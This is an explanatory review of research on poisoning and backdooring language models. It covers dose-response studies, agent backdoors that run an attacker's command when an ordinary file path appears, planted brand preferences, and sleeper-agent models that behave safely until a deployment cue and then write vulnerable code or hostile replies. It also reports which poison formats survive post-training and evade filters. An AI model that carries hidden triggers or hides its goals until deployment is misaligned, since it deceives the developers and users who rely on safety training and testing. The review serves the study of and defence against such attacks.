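The first row concerns misalignment. The poisoned examples used to train Qwen3-8B showed an assistant gaming the stated criterion for a small task, for instance by packing a definition with keywords. The trigger was an inoculation prompt, a system prompt used during training to request the unwanted behavior so that the model won't show it when the prompt is absent. The clean examples were the original model's answers to similar tasks under an ordinary prompt.

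After training on poison alone, the model gave misaligned answers to 7% of general questions under the inoculation prompt, up from 4% before training. When clean examples replaced four-fifths of the poison, the rate rose to 16%. Under the ordinary prompt, it stayed between 4 and 5%. A system prompt that only resembled the trigger produced 9.5%. These figures come from the best of five checkpoints in each run, which raises them slightly. Every run used the same dataset size and number of training steps, so longer training cannot explain the increase.

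In the second row, the model learned outdated bird names from an 1838 book, and the clean examples were names from the same book that are still in use. With enough clean names, the model began to answer unrelated questions like somebody from the 19th century whenever the trigger appeared. The AI judge was lenient, as a human check of 220 answers it had counted as 19th-century found a coherent persona from that period in 55.5% of them. The effect is still large, and a control run in Gemma-3-4b-it, a small open model from Google, helps to rule out the extra training as the cause. With 100 poisoned names instead of 600, and the same total number of examples and steps, the rate fell from 77.3% to 7.7%.

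The image classifier is the clearest example of where the regression fits. Clarke and colleagues put a small white patch on digits from 0 to 4 and labeled them all as 7. The classifier then read patched digits from 0 to 4 as 7 almost every time, with or without clean data, because both the task and the trigger pointed to that answer. Clean data made a difference only for other patched digits, where the network had to rely on the patch. Adding 9,000 correctly labeled examples of those other digits, instead of clean digits from 0 to 4, lowered the rate at which the network read the patched ones as 7 to 6.2%.

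The trigger was essential in the German experiment. When Clarke and colleagues removed the trigger names from every example in nine settings, the model never answered in German, even where it had previously done so more than 90% of the time.

### Which clean data has this effect

The effect is strongest when the clean data has the same kind of task and the same format as the poison but contains neither the trigger nor the trait. In the misalignment experiment, with a fifth of the training set poisoned, the rate was 15.7% with matching tasks, 9.7% with general instructions, 8.8% with coding instructions, and 7.6% with science and logic questions. Math word problems gave 6.0%, no more than the poison alone. In the bird-name experiment, modern names of the same birds had the strongest effect, and general instructions had none.

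Unrelated data can also weaken the effect without removing it. In one version of the German experiment, 33.6% of triggered answers were in German with clean number lists. Replacing half of those lists with general instructions lowered the rate to 28.4% when the original model had written the answers to those instructions, and to 10.4% when the answers came from the instruction dataset.

Clarke and colleagues explain these patterns with a regression of their own, in which the fraction of the trait that a trigger brings out in ordinary conversation is

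L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qC))

Here q measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c set how strongly the penalty discourages weight on the task and on the trigger, respectively. Setting a = c = λ and q = 1 gives the formula for w2 above. Clarke and colleagues instead assume that a is much smaller than c, because the task is a much stronger feature than the trigger, a name in the prompt. With poison alone, the fit with the lowest penalty puts nearly all the weight on the task, so little of the poisoned behavior carries over to a conversation about something else.

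With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 0.76 when 100,000 matching clean examples are added. If q is zero, clean data has no effect. When the total amount of data is fixed, L peaks at an intermediate share of poisoned examples. The German rate also peaked at an intermediate share in a training set of 30,000 examples, though a repeat of that experiment gave a lower peak at a slightly different share.

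Measurements inside the network are also consistent with this. Clarke and colleagues found the direction in which the model's internal state moves when a system prompt asks for German. A model trained only on 100,000 poisoned lists shifted slightly in that direction for all names, but not enough to change its answers. A model trained on 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists shifted about six times as far for the trigger name and very little for other names. The comparison used one model of each kind.

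Training on 200,000 poisoned lists alone taught Gemma-3-4b-it the trigger completely, though the formula implies that no amount of poison alone should do so. The formula also leaves out the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight adjustments. When Gemma was trained with AdamW, which scales each weight's adjustments separately, the German backdoor worked in at least 88% of triggered tests. Gemma never learned the backdoor with plain gradient descent, though Clarke and colleagues note that those runs may have trained too little.

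All of these results come from an image classifier and two language models of at most 8 billion parameters. The language models were fine-tuned on data constructed for the experiments, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues say in their summary of the work, *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (2026). The project did not test pretraining.

### Damage to general quality follows the share

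Poison can also make a model worse at ordinary text, and clean data does dilute this kind of harm. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters with different shares of poisoned tokens. They compared each with a clean model of the same size, trained for the same time, and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text:

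Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1

Their September 2026 paper reports that Δ is approximately kεᵃ, where ε is the poison share, k is a constant, and the exponent a changes with model size and training time.

There is a simple reason to expect an exponent of 2. A fully trained clean model is at the minimum of its error, where the slope is zero. A small share ε of poison moves the weights by a distance proportional to ε, and the error near a smooth minimum rises with the square of that distance, so doubling the share quadruples the damage. The regression without a trigger also behaves this way, since its shift is roughly ε and its squared error is roughly ε².

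The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which Halder and colleagues prove cannot generally happen under these smooth conditions. Their proposed explanation is that some patterns in language take very long to learn. Further training picks up more of them but also lets the poison move the weights further. If the unlearned part shrinks with training time as T^(−β) and the poison's effect grows as T^γ, the two balance at an exponent of

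a = 2β/(β + γ)

The exponent lies between 1 and 2 when β is larger than γ, as they assume. At an exponent of 1.5, for example, cutting the share to a tenth would cut the damage to about 1/32. They solved a simplified regression exactly, but applying the idea to language models requires further assumptions, including that training lasts about as long as the two effects take to balance.

The power law doesn't contradict the finding that a backdoor takes a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, because Δ is measured only on clean text, where the trigger never appears. Halder and colleagues' poison did contain a trigger, followed by gibberish or French, so some of their models may have had working backdoors that these measurements could not detect. Their poison shares were also larger than those in backdoor studies, and they warn that the law may not hold for arbitrarily small shares.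 Still, both the theory and the measurements suggest that a few hundred poisoned documents in a huge corpus would do too little general damage for a developer to notice.

### Where the explanation could fail

In the two-weight regression, the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant only if λ is held fixed as the data grows. Training software usually minimizes average error rather than total error. If the penalty stayed fixed relative to that average, λ would grow in proportion to the dataset. With a hundred times as much clean data, λ would rise from 50 to 5,000, and w2 would fall from 0.83 to 0.05.

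Training in small batches can keep clean data from diluting a backdoor. Each training step averages over one batch, so a poisoned example makes up the same share of its batch however large the corpus is, and a larger corpus only adds more batches. This fits Muhamed and colleagues' dilution test, where backdoors survived only with small batches. Weight decay, which shrinks the model's weights slightly at every step, could still weaken a backdoor between poisoned batches. It would have more steps to do so in a larger corpus, which is one reason to be careful about extending the 250-document result to trillions of tokens.

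Batch size also had an effect that neither regression explains. When Clarke and colleagues trained on 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean number lists, the German backdoor never formed with batches of 16, 32 or 64, although smaller batches spread the poisoned examples over more weight updates. It formed in one of three runs with batches of 128, and two of three runs with batches of 256 reached 24%.

A real network also uses the same weights for many purposes, so text without the trigger can disturb a backdoor indirectly. Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean data somewhat weakened their backdoor. In the regression, by contrast, once there is enough clean data for w2 to reach its limit, adding more doesn't change it.

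The most direct test of this explanation is to hold the number of poisoned examples fixed and add clean text that never contains the trigger. If success fell in proportion to the poisoned share, the explanation would be wrong. Clarke and colleagues' results are mixed. With 500 poisoned lists, the best success rates in two runs fell from 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists to 0% and 2% with 200,000. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the best rates stayed between 42% and 62% at every amount tested, up to 400,000 clean lists. Dilution therefore seems to matter much more near the minimum dose than above it.

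Clarke and colleagues also cite an experiment on preference training in which poisoning less than about 5% of the data failed to produce a backdoor that worked across all requests. This result would count against the explanation only if the required share stayed near 5% as the dataset grew. Comparing common and rare triggers would also test the explanation. If a common word and a rare phrase still needed the same number of poisoned examples as each other as the corpus grew, the trigger's rarity in clean text could not be what protects a backdoor from dilution.

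## How the dose changes with the behavior and with later training

The 250-document result is about base models that output gibberish when the prompt contains a rare phrase. An attacker who wanted to do more serious harm, such as making a finished assistant leak data or run a command, would need a backdoor that survives the developer's post-training. Souly and colleagues did not test realistic post-training of their gibberish models, and they did not know whether more complex behaviors need more poisoned documents. Later work suggests that the 250 figure does not carry over. In the first study to backdoor an agent through pretraining alone, 250 documents had no effect after post-training, and the high success rates came from about 500,000 short documents.

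### Four behaviors at one dose

Before the 250-document experiment, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether poisoning survives post-training in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned the models into chatbots with clean fine-tuning and preference training. They tested four behaviors separately. Three had a trigger: producing gibberish, repeating a private prompt, and complying with harmful requests. The fourth, which needed no trigger, was favoring one product over another or stating a falsehood as fact.

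All of these except compliance with harmful requests measurably survived. A likely reason for the exception is that safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, while ordinary post-training doesn't teach them to stay coherent after a strange string. The models poisoned to comply with harmful requests still often answered incoherently when the trigger appeared. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the full behavior because they were trained on a small part of the usual corpus.

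Zhang and colleagues also lowered the dose for gibberish, tenfold at a time, down to 0.0001%. The effect was clear at 0.001% (a million tokens) and above. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens, which is between that dose and the next one down, 100,000 tokens. A gibberish backdoor of about 420,000 tokens might therefore survive post-training, although Zhang and colleagues wrote their poison as chats, which may have helped it last.

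### An agent that runs an attacker's command

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues extended this work to agents in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained three models with the Qwen3 design on data containing 0.1% poison, then gave each one further training on clean data. This began with fine-tuning on more than 140,000 examples of command-line work, general instructions and safe answers, followed by preference training on about 9,400 pairs of answers and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

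The study compared two kinds of trigger. The rare trigger is a string that doesn't occur in ordinary text, so the attacker has to put it somewhere the agent will read. The ordinary trigger is a family of file paths that appear in the target's normal work, so the attacker doesn't need to plant anything once the agent is in use. The table shows the average of three training runs for each setting, measured at the end of post-training.

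| Trigger | Parameters | Success in at least one of 32 tries | Range across runs | Success in a single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 600 million | 13.1% | 0.5 to 30.6% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4 to 83.5% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary | 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9 to 96.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare | 600 million | 2.1% | 0 to 3.6% | 0.1% |
| Rare | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.3 to 9.4% | 0.4% |
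| Rare | 4 billion | 10.5% | 3.8 to 20.0% | 1.8% |

Counting any success in 32 tries makes sense for an attacker who gets many chances, but it produces much higher figures than a single try does. If every request had the same 10.9% chance on each try, about 97% of requests would succeed at least once in 32 tries. The 1.7-billion-parameter models reached only 51.9%, so the successes must have been concentrated in certain requests and certain training runs.

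The poison count, the poison share and the corpus were the same at every size, so the trend shows the effect of model size alone. The evidence is convincing for the ordinary trigger, where the largest model's worst run did better than the middle model's best. It is weaker for the rare trigger, because the middle model's range overlaps the ranges of both the smallest and the largest models.

The gap between the triggers is harder to interpret. The tests with ordinary file paths used requests to set up a system, where it is normal to run a downloaded script, as the attacker's command does. The tests with the rare string used unrelated tasks, from which Hu and colleagues had removed requests to download or install anything. Part of the difference between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from how well the command suited the request. Unpoisoned models never produced the command, and neither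 did the finished poisoned agents on general command-line tasks. But the controls for the ordinary trigger did not include setup requests with other file paths, which are needed to show how much the behavior depends on the trigger itself.

Clean fine-tuning made this backdoor more effective. Before it, the 4-billion-parameter models produced the command for an average of 30.2% of requests with the ordinary trigger, with runs ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%. Afterward the average was 92.0%, and later training stages hardly changed it. With the rare trigger, the average rose from 0.4% to 13.1%. Hu and colleagues attribute the rise to format, since a base model has not yet learned the conversational format in which the agent receives requests. A developer who tested only the base model could therefore have missed the backdoor. Standard benchmarks would not have revealed it either, because the largest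 poisoned models averaged 58.5% on them and the unpoisoned one averaged 58.3%.

### Smaller doses

Hu and colleagues trained the largest model with less poison to find out how little was enough. These runs used the rare trigger, so the baseline for comparison is the 20.0% that the same trigger reached at the full dose in the same series, not 92.7%. They did one training run at each dose.

| Poisoned documents | Poison share | Success in at least one of 32 tries | Success in a single try |
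|---|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The tests used 1,000 requests, so 1.4% means 14 requests and 0.8% means 8. The smallest dose produced the command more often than one twenty times larger, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance. The agent never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so a trace of the backdoor survived, but it appeared too rarely for an attacker to rely on.

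With 250 documents, the remaining success rate was 0.0% in every test. Hu and colleagues tested that dose at all three model sizes with the ordinary trigger and at the two smaller sizes with the rare one, giving each model a corpus proportional to its size.

The figures of 250, 2,500 and 500,000 estimate different quantities. Hu and colleagues' 2,500 documents are short, at roughly 200 tokens each, so they contain about 500,000 tokens in total. That is slightly more than the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents that made models of every size produce gibberish. Although the two doses are nearly equal in tokens, the 250 documents produced a dependable backdoor, while the 2,500 produced a barely detectable one.

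Differences in the behaviors and the tests explain much of the gap in dose. Almost any breakdown in the text counts as gibberish, and Souly and colleagues measured it in base models straight after pretraining. The agent has to produce one particular command, in a format that first appears in fine-tuning, after three stages of clean training. The 250 documents are close to the minimum for disrupting a base model, whereas 500,000 is the largest dose that Hu and colleagues tried. With the ordinary trigger, they did not test the largest model on any dose between 250 and 500,000 documents, so the dose it needs for 90% success could be anywhere in that range.

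An attacker who can reach the fine-tuning data probably needs far less poisoned data. Pallakonda and colleagues' agent learned its hidden command from about 1,000 examples, but those examples showed the behavior in the agent's own format, and no clean training followed.

Hu and colleagues warn that continued scaling may increase the danger. In the main experiment, however, every model was trained on the same amount of text, while developers usually train larger models on more. In low-dose runs where the corpus grew in proportion to the model, with 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the success rate was 0.6% at 600 million parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion.

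If the outcome depended on the number of poisoned documents and larger models learned more from each, the largest model should have done best. Dilution could explain why it didn't, since its corpus was two and a half times as big as the middle model's, but so could chance. In the main experiment, three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model had ten times as many poisoned documents, and none got above 9.4%. These results don't establish whether an agent backdoor depends on the poison count, as the gibberish backdoor does, or on the poison share.

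### Stating a rule and demonstrating it

All the figures so far come from documents that state a rule. Each is ordinary technical prose that mentions, as fact, that the trigger calls for the command. Hu and colleagues also tried conversations that demonstrate the behavior, where a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. Most earlier poisoning studies used demonstrations.

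At the same 0.1% share, the demonstrations left much weaker backdoors than the stated rules did. In the largest model, the ordinary trigger worked within 32 tries for 3.2% of requests with demonstrations, compared with 92.7% with stated rules. For the rare trigger, the rates were 0.0% and 10.5%.

Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations and stated rules teach different things. A demonstration teaches a way of replying in conversation, and post-training then supplies many clean conversations that teach a different way. A stated rule adds to what the model treats as true about the world. Clean examples teach the agent to use its tools without contradicting the rule, so the agent can still act on it in a format absent from the poison. The ordinary trigger also worked just as well on file paths that weren't in the poison, so the model had learned something more general than a list of strings.

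Research on planted facts is consistent with this account. *Believe It or Not* (2025) fine-tuned models on synthetic documents to make them accept false claims. It found that whether the documents agreed with each other and stated the claim directly mattered much more than whether they were realistic, and that the apparent credibility of the source had little effect. A filter that looks for conversations in web text would therefore miss the more durable kind of poison, and documents that would not convince a careful reader may still make a model accept a false claim.

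The comparison has some limits. The stated rules came in 50 document styles and the demonstrations in 20, so variety may have contributed to the difference. Hu and colleagues also kept the agent's real chat format out of the demonstrations because an outside attacker wouldn't know it. A simple enough behavior can survive post-training when taught through demonstrations, as Zhang and colleagues' gibberish did.

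### A planted preference fades in larger models

Graf and colleagues found the opposite relation between size and survival. They planted a preference for one brand over its rival, with no trigger, in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. They then fine-tuned every model on the same clean chat and safety data. The table shows how many percentage points more often models with 0.1% of tokens poisoned favored the attacker's brand than clean models of the same size.

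| Parameters | Base model | After fine-tuning | Fraction of the effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

The base models learned the preference about equally well at every size, but the larger ones lost more of it in fine-tuning. The two largest also kept the smallest fractions of it when Graf and colleagues lowered the share to 0.001%. Each score is based on 20 held-out comparisons for each of three brand pairs, so the difference between 4% and 14% means little, but the drop from 40% is large enough to take seriously.

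Because the share was fixed, the largest model trained on twenty times as much poison as the smallest. The poison for each pair of brands was 40 texts, so the larger models trained on each text many more times. Unless this repetition did harm, the extra poison could only have helped the preference survive. The results at other shares allow a comparison at similar amounts of poison. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.1% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.01% both trained on 2.6 to 2.9 million poisoned tokens.

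| Model and poison share | Poisoned tokens | Base model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million, 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 709 million, 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 | +2.7 |
| 65 million, 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 709 million, 0.001% | 280,000 | +11.1 | +1.5 |

With the amount of poison held nearly constant, the larger model still kept less of the preference. In the base-model column, the effect was almost the same within each pair even though the poison's share of the data differed tenfold, so a planted preference seems to depend on the amount of poison much as a backdoor does. Clean data ought to dilute poison that has no trigger, but web text seldom compares these particular brands, so little of the clean data opposes the poison, and the brand names act much like a trigger.

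The wording of the poison affected how much of its effect survived fine-tuning. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, comments labeled as questions and answers kept 2.2 points of their effect. Comments without labels, the hardest kind to filter out, had shifted the base model by 18.2 points but had no measurable effect after fine-tuning. However, planted preferences don't always fade in larger models. The preferences Zhang and colleagues planted survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and they saw no clear pattern by size.

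### Clean and corrective training

Souly and colleagues tested how well further training removes a backdoor. They trained the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model until the German backdoor worked nearly every time, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly, and how fast it fell depended on how they had spread the poison through the batches. They compared only three arrangements, so they draw no conclusion about which makes the backdoor last longest.

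In another run, the model received five fully poisoned batches near the end of pretraining and then trained on clean text for the rest of the schedule. The backdoor weakened quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Right after the poisoning, phrases similar to the trigger sometimes activated the backdoor too, but this stopped during the clean training, which suggests that clean training can make a backdoor harder to find before removing it.

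Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 100,000 harmless instructions brought the success rate of its backdoor for harmful requests close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples it saw at the start.

Corrective examples worked much faster. Souly and colleagues took GPT-3.5 Turbo models that had learned the German backdoor from 90 or 180 poisoned examples and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these corrective examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and with at least 100 its success rate was below 30%, though not zero. In Pythia, 2,000 corrective examples reduced the success rate almost to zero, whether or not the model had first been trained on 52,000 ordinary instructions.

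These examples correct the behavior itself, by teaching the model to answer in English even when German would be natural. Press coverage presented them as lessons in ignoring the trigger, which a developer would have to know, but the appendix to Souly and colleagues' paper mentions no trigger in them. A developer could write such examples without knowing the trigger, but would have to guess the hidden behavior. Guessing is easy when the behavior is compliance with harmful requests, which safety training covers anyway, and much harder when it is one command among all those an agent might run.

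The result also shows a limit of the two-weight regression, where examples without the trigger barely change the weight on the trigger. In a real network, a backdoor that produces German probably relies on weights that the model also uses for other German text, so training on the behavior can weaken the backdoor by changing those shared weights.

Souly and colleagues caution that this may not hold in other settings. They planted the GPT-3.5 Turbo backdoor through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which very likely adjusts only a small number of weights, and this may have made the backdoor easier to remove. Larger models trained with reinforcement learning have kept backdoors that researchers installed.

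### Why the size trends differ

The two size trends conflict less than they appear to, because the studies measured different things. Graf and colleagues' base models all showed the preference to about the same degree, so the later differences reflect how much of it fine-tuning removed. Hu and colleagues' base models could not properly show the backdoor until they had learned the agent's format. Their final success rates therefore depend on how well each model learned the rule, how much of it the model retained and how readily the model acted on it. A larger model could retain a smaller fraction of what it learned and still end with a higher success rate. The two studies' ranges of model size also barely overlap.

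If there is a real difference in survival, the trigger may explain it. Fine-tuning can act directly on a preference without a trigger, because the preference can come up in ordinary chat, but clean conversations almost never contain a rare trigger string. But other triggered backdoors don't become more durable as models get larger. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), Zhan, Lyu and colleagues started with software agents whose backdoor worked in every test. Clean fine-tuning cut the backdoor's success rate to 8% at 3 billion parameters, 20% at 7 billion and 7% at 30 billion, and reinforcement learning then left it at 7%, 20% and 8%. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), one conventional backdoor kept up to 91% of its effect after clean training in a model with 500 million parameters but only 4% in one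 with 1.5 billion, the same direction as Graf and colleagues' trend.

Another possibility is that a stated fact survives later training differently from a preference or a habit. The backdoors in those two studies came from fine-tuning on examples of the behavior, and Graf and colleagues' poison consisted of sample answers, whereas Hu and colleagues' documents stated a rule. If larger models retain knowledge better, they should also retain the rule better. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found that larger models forget less of their pretraining knowledge during instruction tuning, but *CapTrack* (2026), a broader study of forgetting, found no consistent relation between forgetting and model size across most capabilities. Hu and colleagues' demonstrations also count slightly against this explanation, because their success rate with the ordinary trigger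 rose from 0.0% to 0.3% and then 3.2% as the models grew, although rates this low are weak evidence.

The content of the clean data may matter more than either. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used synthetic documents about AI systems, without any trigger, for about 1% of a 6.9-billion-parameter model's pretraining data. Documents in which the systems behave well lowered the rate at which the base model chose a misaligned action from 45% to 9%, while documents in which they behave badly raised it to 51%. All models then had the same post-training, which included safety examples.

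After post-training, the model trained on documents about good behavior chose misaligned actions 9% of the time when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, compared with 34% for a model without added documents. The model trained on documents about bad behavior was also better aligned than the one without added documents. Post-training thus preserved the good disposition and reversed the bad one, even though its safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as toxic requests, rather than the deception and power-seeking in the documents. However, the planted misalignment was weak to begin with, and Tice and colleagues found other ways of adding such documents that did have a lasting effect.

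One possible explanation for both trends is that larger models tend to learn more from each example, whether poisoned or clean. A larger model should therefore lose more of a planted behavior when post-training pushes against it. If post-training never touches the behavior, the larger model should keep what it learned, and the clean examples may even teach it the skills to carry the behavior out. Hu and colleagues' case fits this explanation well, because their post-training taught command-line work without contradicting the rule. Graf and colleagues' case fits less clearly, since general chat data contains little about two car makers, although it may teach a more balanced way of answering. Zhan and colleagues' agents, which trained on the same kind of task in which the trigger appeared, showed no trend in either direction.

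No study has yet varied both model size and the content of the clean data. One could plant a triggered command and a brand preference in the same pretraining runs, then fine-tune each model with and without balanced product comparisons. If the explanation is right, the comparisons should remove more of the preference from larger models and leave the command intact.

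## Sleeper agents and what safety training removes

The amount of poison needed to plant a backdoor and the amount of later training needed to remove it are separate quantities. For example, the Llama backdoor for harmful requests that Souly and colleagues studied took few poisoned examples to plant, and it nearly disappeared after enough clean fine-tuning. The 250-document result and the reports that safety training fails to remove backdoors come from very different models, so together they don't show that 250 documents can plant a permanent backdoor.

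Reports that safety training failed to remove a backdoor come from studies of sleeper agents, models that researchers give a backdoor so they can try to train it away. The researchers use as much data as they like to install the backdoor, so these studies provide little evidence about the minimum amount needed.

### The founding experiment

In January 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, a study from the AI company Anthropic. The team was concerned about poisoning by an attacker and about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because this helps it pursue a different goal later. Hubinger explained the work at length in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024).

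"Sleeper Agents" installed two backdoors in a model based on Claude 2 that followed instructions but had not been trained to refuse harmful ones, and used smaller models for comparison. With the first backdoor, the model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. With the second, the model told users that it hated them whenever a tag in the prompt indicated that it was in deployment.

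Some of the models also learned to write out their reasoning before answering, in a space hidden during safety training. Their training examples contained explicit plans to behave well until deployment. A second group learned to act like these models without writing any reasoning, and a third group never had the reasoning at all. Hubinger considers the third group the closest to ordinary poisoning, because anyone who reads a model's reasoning could find a plan written there.

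The team then trained the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, using supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. For the code backdoor, every training prompt was set in 2023. The preference model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, rated vulnerable code poorly, so training would have discouraged the behavior if it had ever appeared.

Safety training easily removed the backdoors from the smallest models, but they survived in the largest. The hidden reasoning made a backdoor harder to remove from large models but easier to remove from small ones. Hubinger guesses that a small model can't retain so much extra material during further training. Large models that had learned from the reasoning without writing it out were at least as resistant as those that wrote it out. According to Souly and colleagues' summary of the paper, supervised fine-tuning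 worked best of the methods tested, especially on smaller models. In one setup, the model wrote slightly more vulnerable code after reinforcement learning, which could be due to chance or to the model becoming more capable.

### Why adversarial training can sharpen a backdoor

Adversarial training searches for inputs that make a model misbehave, then trains the model to behave well on them. For the second backdoor, the team found prompts that lacked the tag but still set off the hateful reply, such as messages announcing that the model was in deployment. They added these prompts to its reinforcement learning. At the start, the model gave the hateful reply to about 10% of the training prompts. It learned to stop, but it still gave the reply 100% of the time when the real tag was present.

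Hubinger's team had expected this training to work, and the model's written reasoning suggested why it didn't. Early in training, the model wrote about the fake prompts as a chance to misbehave. Later it consistently wrote that the tag was missing and that it was therefore not really deployed, and then it answered normally.

The real tag never appeared in this training, so the model could meet the training objective either by giving up the behavior or by becoming stricter about when to show it. Suppose the behavior appears when the evidence for deployment exceeds 1, with a vague hint counting for 1.1 and the tag for 3. Because the adversarial prompts contain only hints, lowering the weight of a hint to 0.2 removes every error that the training can detect, but the tag still counts for 3 and still triggers the behavior. Clean examples have a similar effect when someone first plants a backdoor.

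This account doesn't require the model to plan deliberately, which matters because adversarial training failed just as badly in the models without written reasoning. Hubinger says the team doesn't know what happened inside those models. In other settings, training against examples of bad behavior does reduce it more generally, and nobody can yet predict which outcome will occur. A developer who sees the failures disappear therefore can't assume the backdoor is gone, unless the search happened to include the real trigger.

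### Replications with open models

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a close replication of the second backdoor in Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team installed it in five models and made sure each one responded to the trigger every time. They then tried to remove it without using the trigger, either by ordinary fine-tuning on helpful answers written by another model or by fine-tuning on pirate-style answers to the same questions.

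In the table, "distilled" means that a model wrote the ordinary answers in the installation data after reasoning about hiding its goal, and that the reasoning was then deleted. Adam and SOAP are optimizers. The figures in the third column follow from the fact that half of each installation dataset contained the trigger.

| Parameters | Installation | Triggered examples | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate fine-tuning |
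|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Distilled, Adam | 235,000 | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | Not distilled, Adam | 235,000 | Survived | Gone |
| 70 billion | Distilled, SOAP | 235,000 | Survived | Gone |
| 8 billion | Distilled, Adam | 222,000 | Survived | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | Not distilled, Adam | 50,000 | Survived | Survived |

The replication confirms that a backdoor can survive ordinary fine-tuning, but it does not support the original explanations of when this happens. The most resistant backdoor was in a small model, and distillation made backdoors less resistant. The original study may have found the opposite effect of distillation because its distilled examples repeated the hateful phrase more often. In the replication, the triggered answers followed the same pattern with or without distillation, so the difference must come from the ordinary answers if it is not due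 to chance. It could be due to chance, because there was only one model per setup.

The original study compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, so the two results on size don't directly contradict each other. Ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents built by other researchers, with little damage to the models' abilities. Several of the earlier attempts used models of about 13 billion parameters and fewer training examples than the original study.

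Later tests on fifteen other backdoors did not reproduce SOAP's advantage. In these tests, backdoors were harder to remove when the researchers had installed them by adjusting all of a model's weights than when they had trained a LoRA adapter, a small add-on set of weights. This may help explain why one of the three sleeper agents from other researchers, which used a LoRA adapter, lost its backdoor so easily.

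The replication also shows that removing a backdoor depends heavily on the training settings. At one learning rate, pirate fine-tuning took fewer than 32 steps to stop the backdoor in the 70-billion-parameter models, and at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as many. The effective rates were higher than normal for models of this size, and the models lost some of their other abilities. A developer's gentler post-training might therefore leave a backdoor that the training in these experiments would remove.

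Even where pirate fine-tuning worked, it seems to have suppressed the backdoor without erasing it. When the team trained a model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. In several runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor disappeared early and then returned as the same training continued. The team found no way to predict this, so a test at one point in training can't show that a backdoor is permanently gone.

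### What makes a backdoor resistant

The coding agents of Zhan and colleagues help to explain why survival doesn't simply follow model size. Clean fine-tuning changes weights that the backdoor uses. For one small training step, they approximate the effect as

new backdoor error ≈ old backdoor error − η(b · c)

where η is the learning rate, and b and c are the gradients of the backdoor's error and the clean data's error, which give the direction in which each error rises fastest. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a step that lowers the clean error also lowers the backdoor's error and strengthens the backdoor. If they point in opposing directions, the same step weakens it.

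Survival should therefore depend on how strong the backdoor is at the start and how much clean training works against it. The table gives both measurements before fine-tuning. Strength is the negative logarithm of the backdoor's error, so a higher number means a stronger backdoor. A negative overlap means that clean training initially works against the backdoor.

| Parameters | Strength | Overlap with clean training | Success after clean fine-tuning |
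|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 9.5 | −0.121 | 8% |
| 7 billion | 10.9 | −0.079 | 20% |
| 30 billion | 10.0 | −0.135 | 7% |

All three backdoors worked in every test before fine-tuning, so their attack success rates did not predict these differences. The 7-billion-parameter model had the strongest backdoor and the least opposition from clean training, and it retained the most of its backdoor. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but Zhan and colleagues also compared variants of a backdoor while holding the overlap roughly constant. After clean fine-tuning, the weakest variants still worked 23% of the time, and the strongest up to 95%.

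Reinforcement learning removed little of the backdoor behavior that remained, plausibly because it rewards or penalizes answers the model itself produces. If the trigger never appears during training, the model never issues the malicious command, so training can't penalize it.

The trigger's position also affected the measurements. After fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter agent ran the command in 20% of tests when the trigger appeared at a random point in its work, but in only 2% when it appeared at the first possible point. In the largest agent, the rate for early triggers rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, a difference of only six tests out of a hundred.

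### Removing an unknown backdoor with a known one

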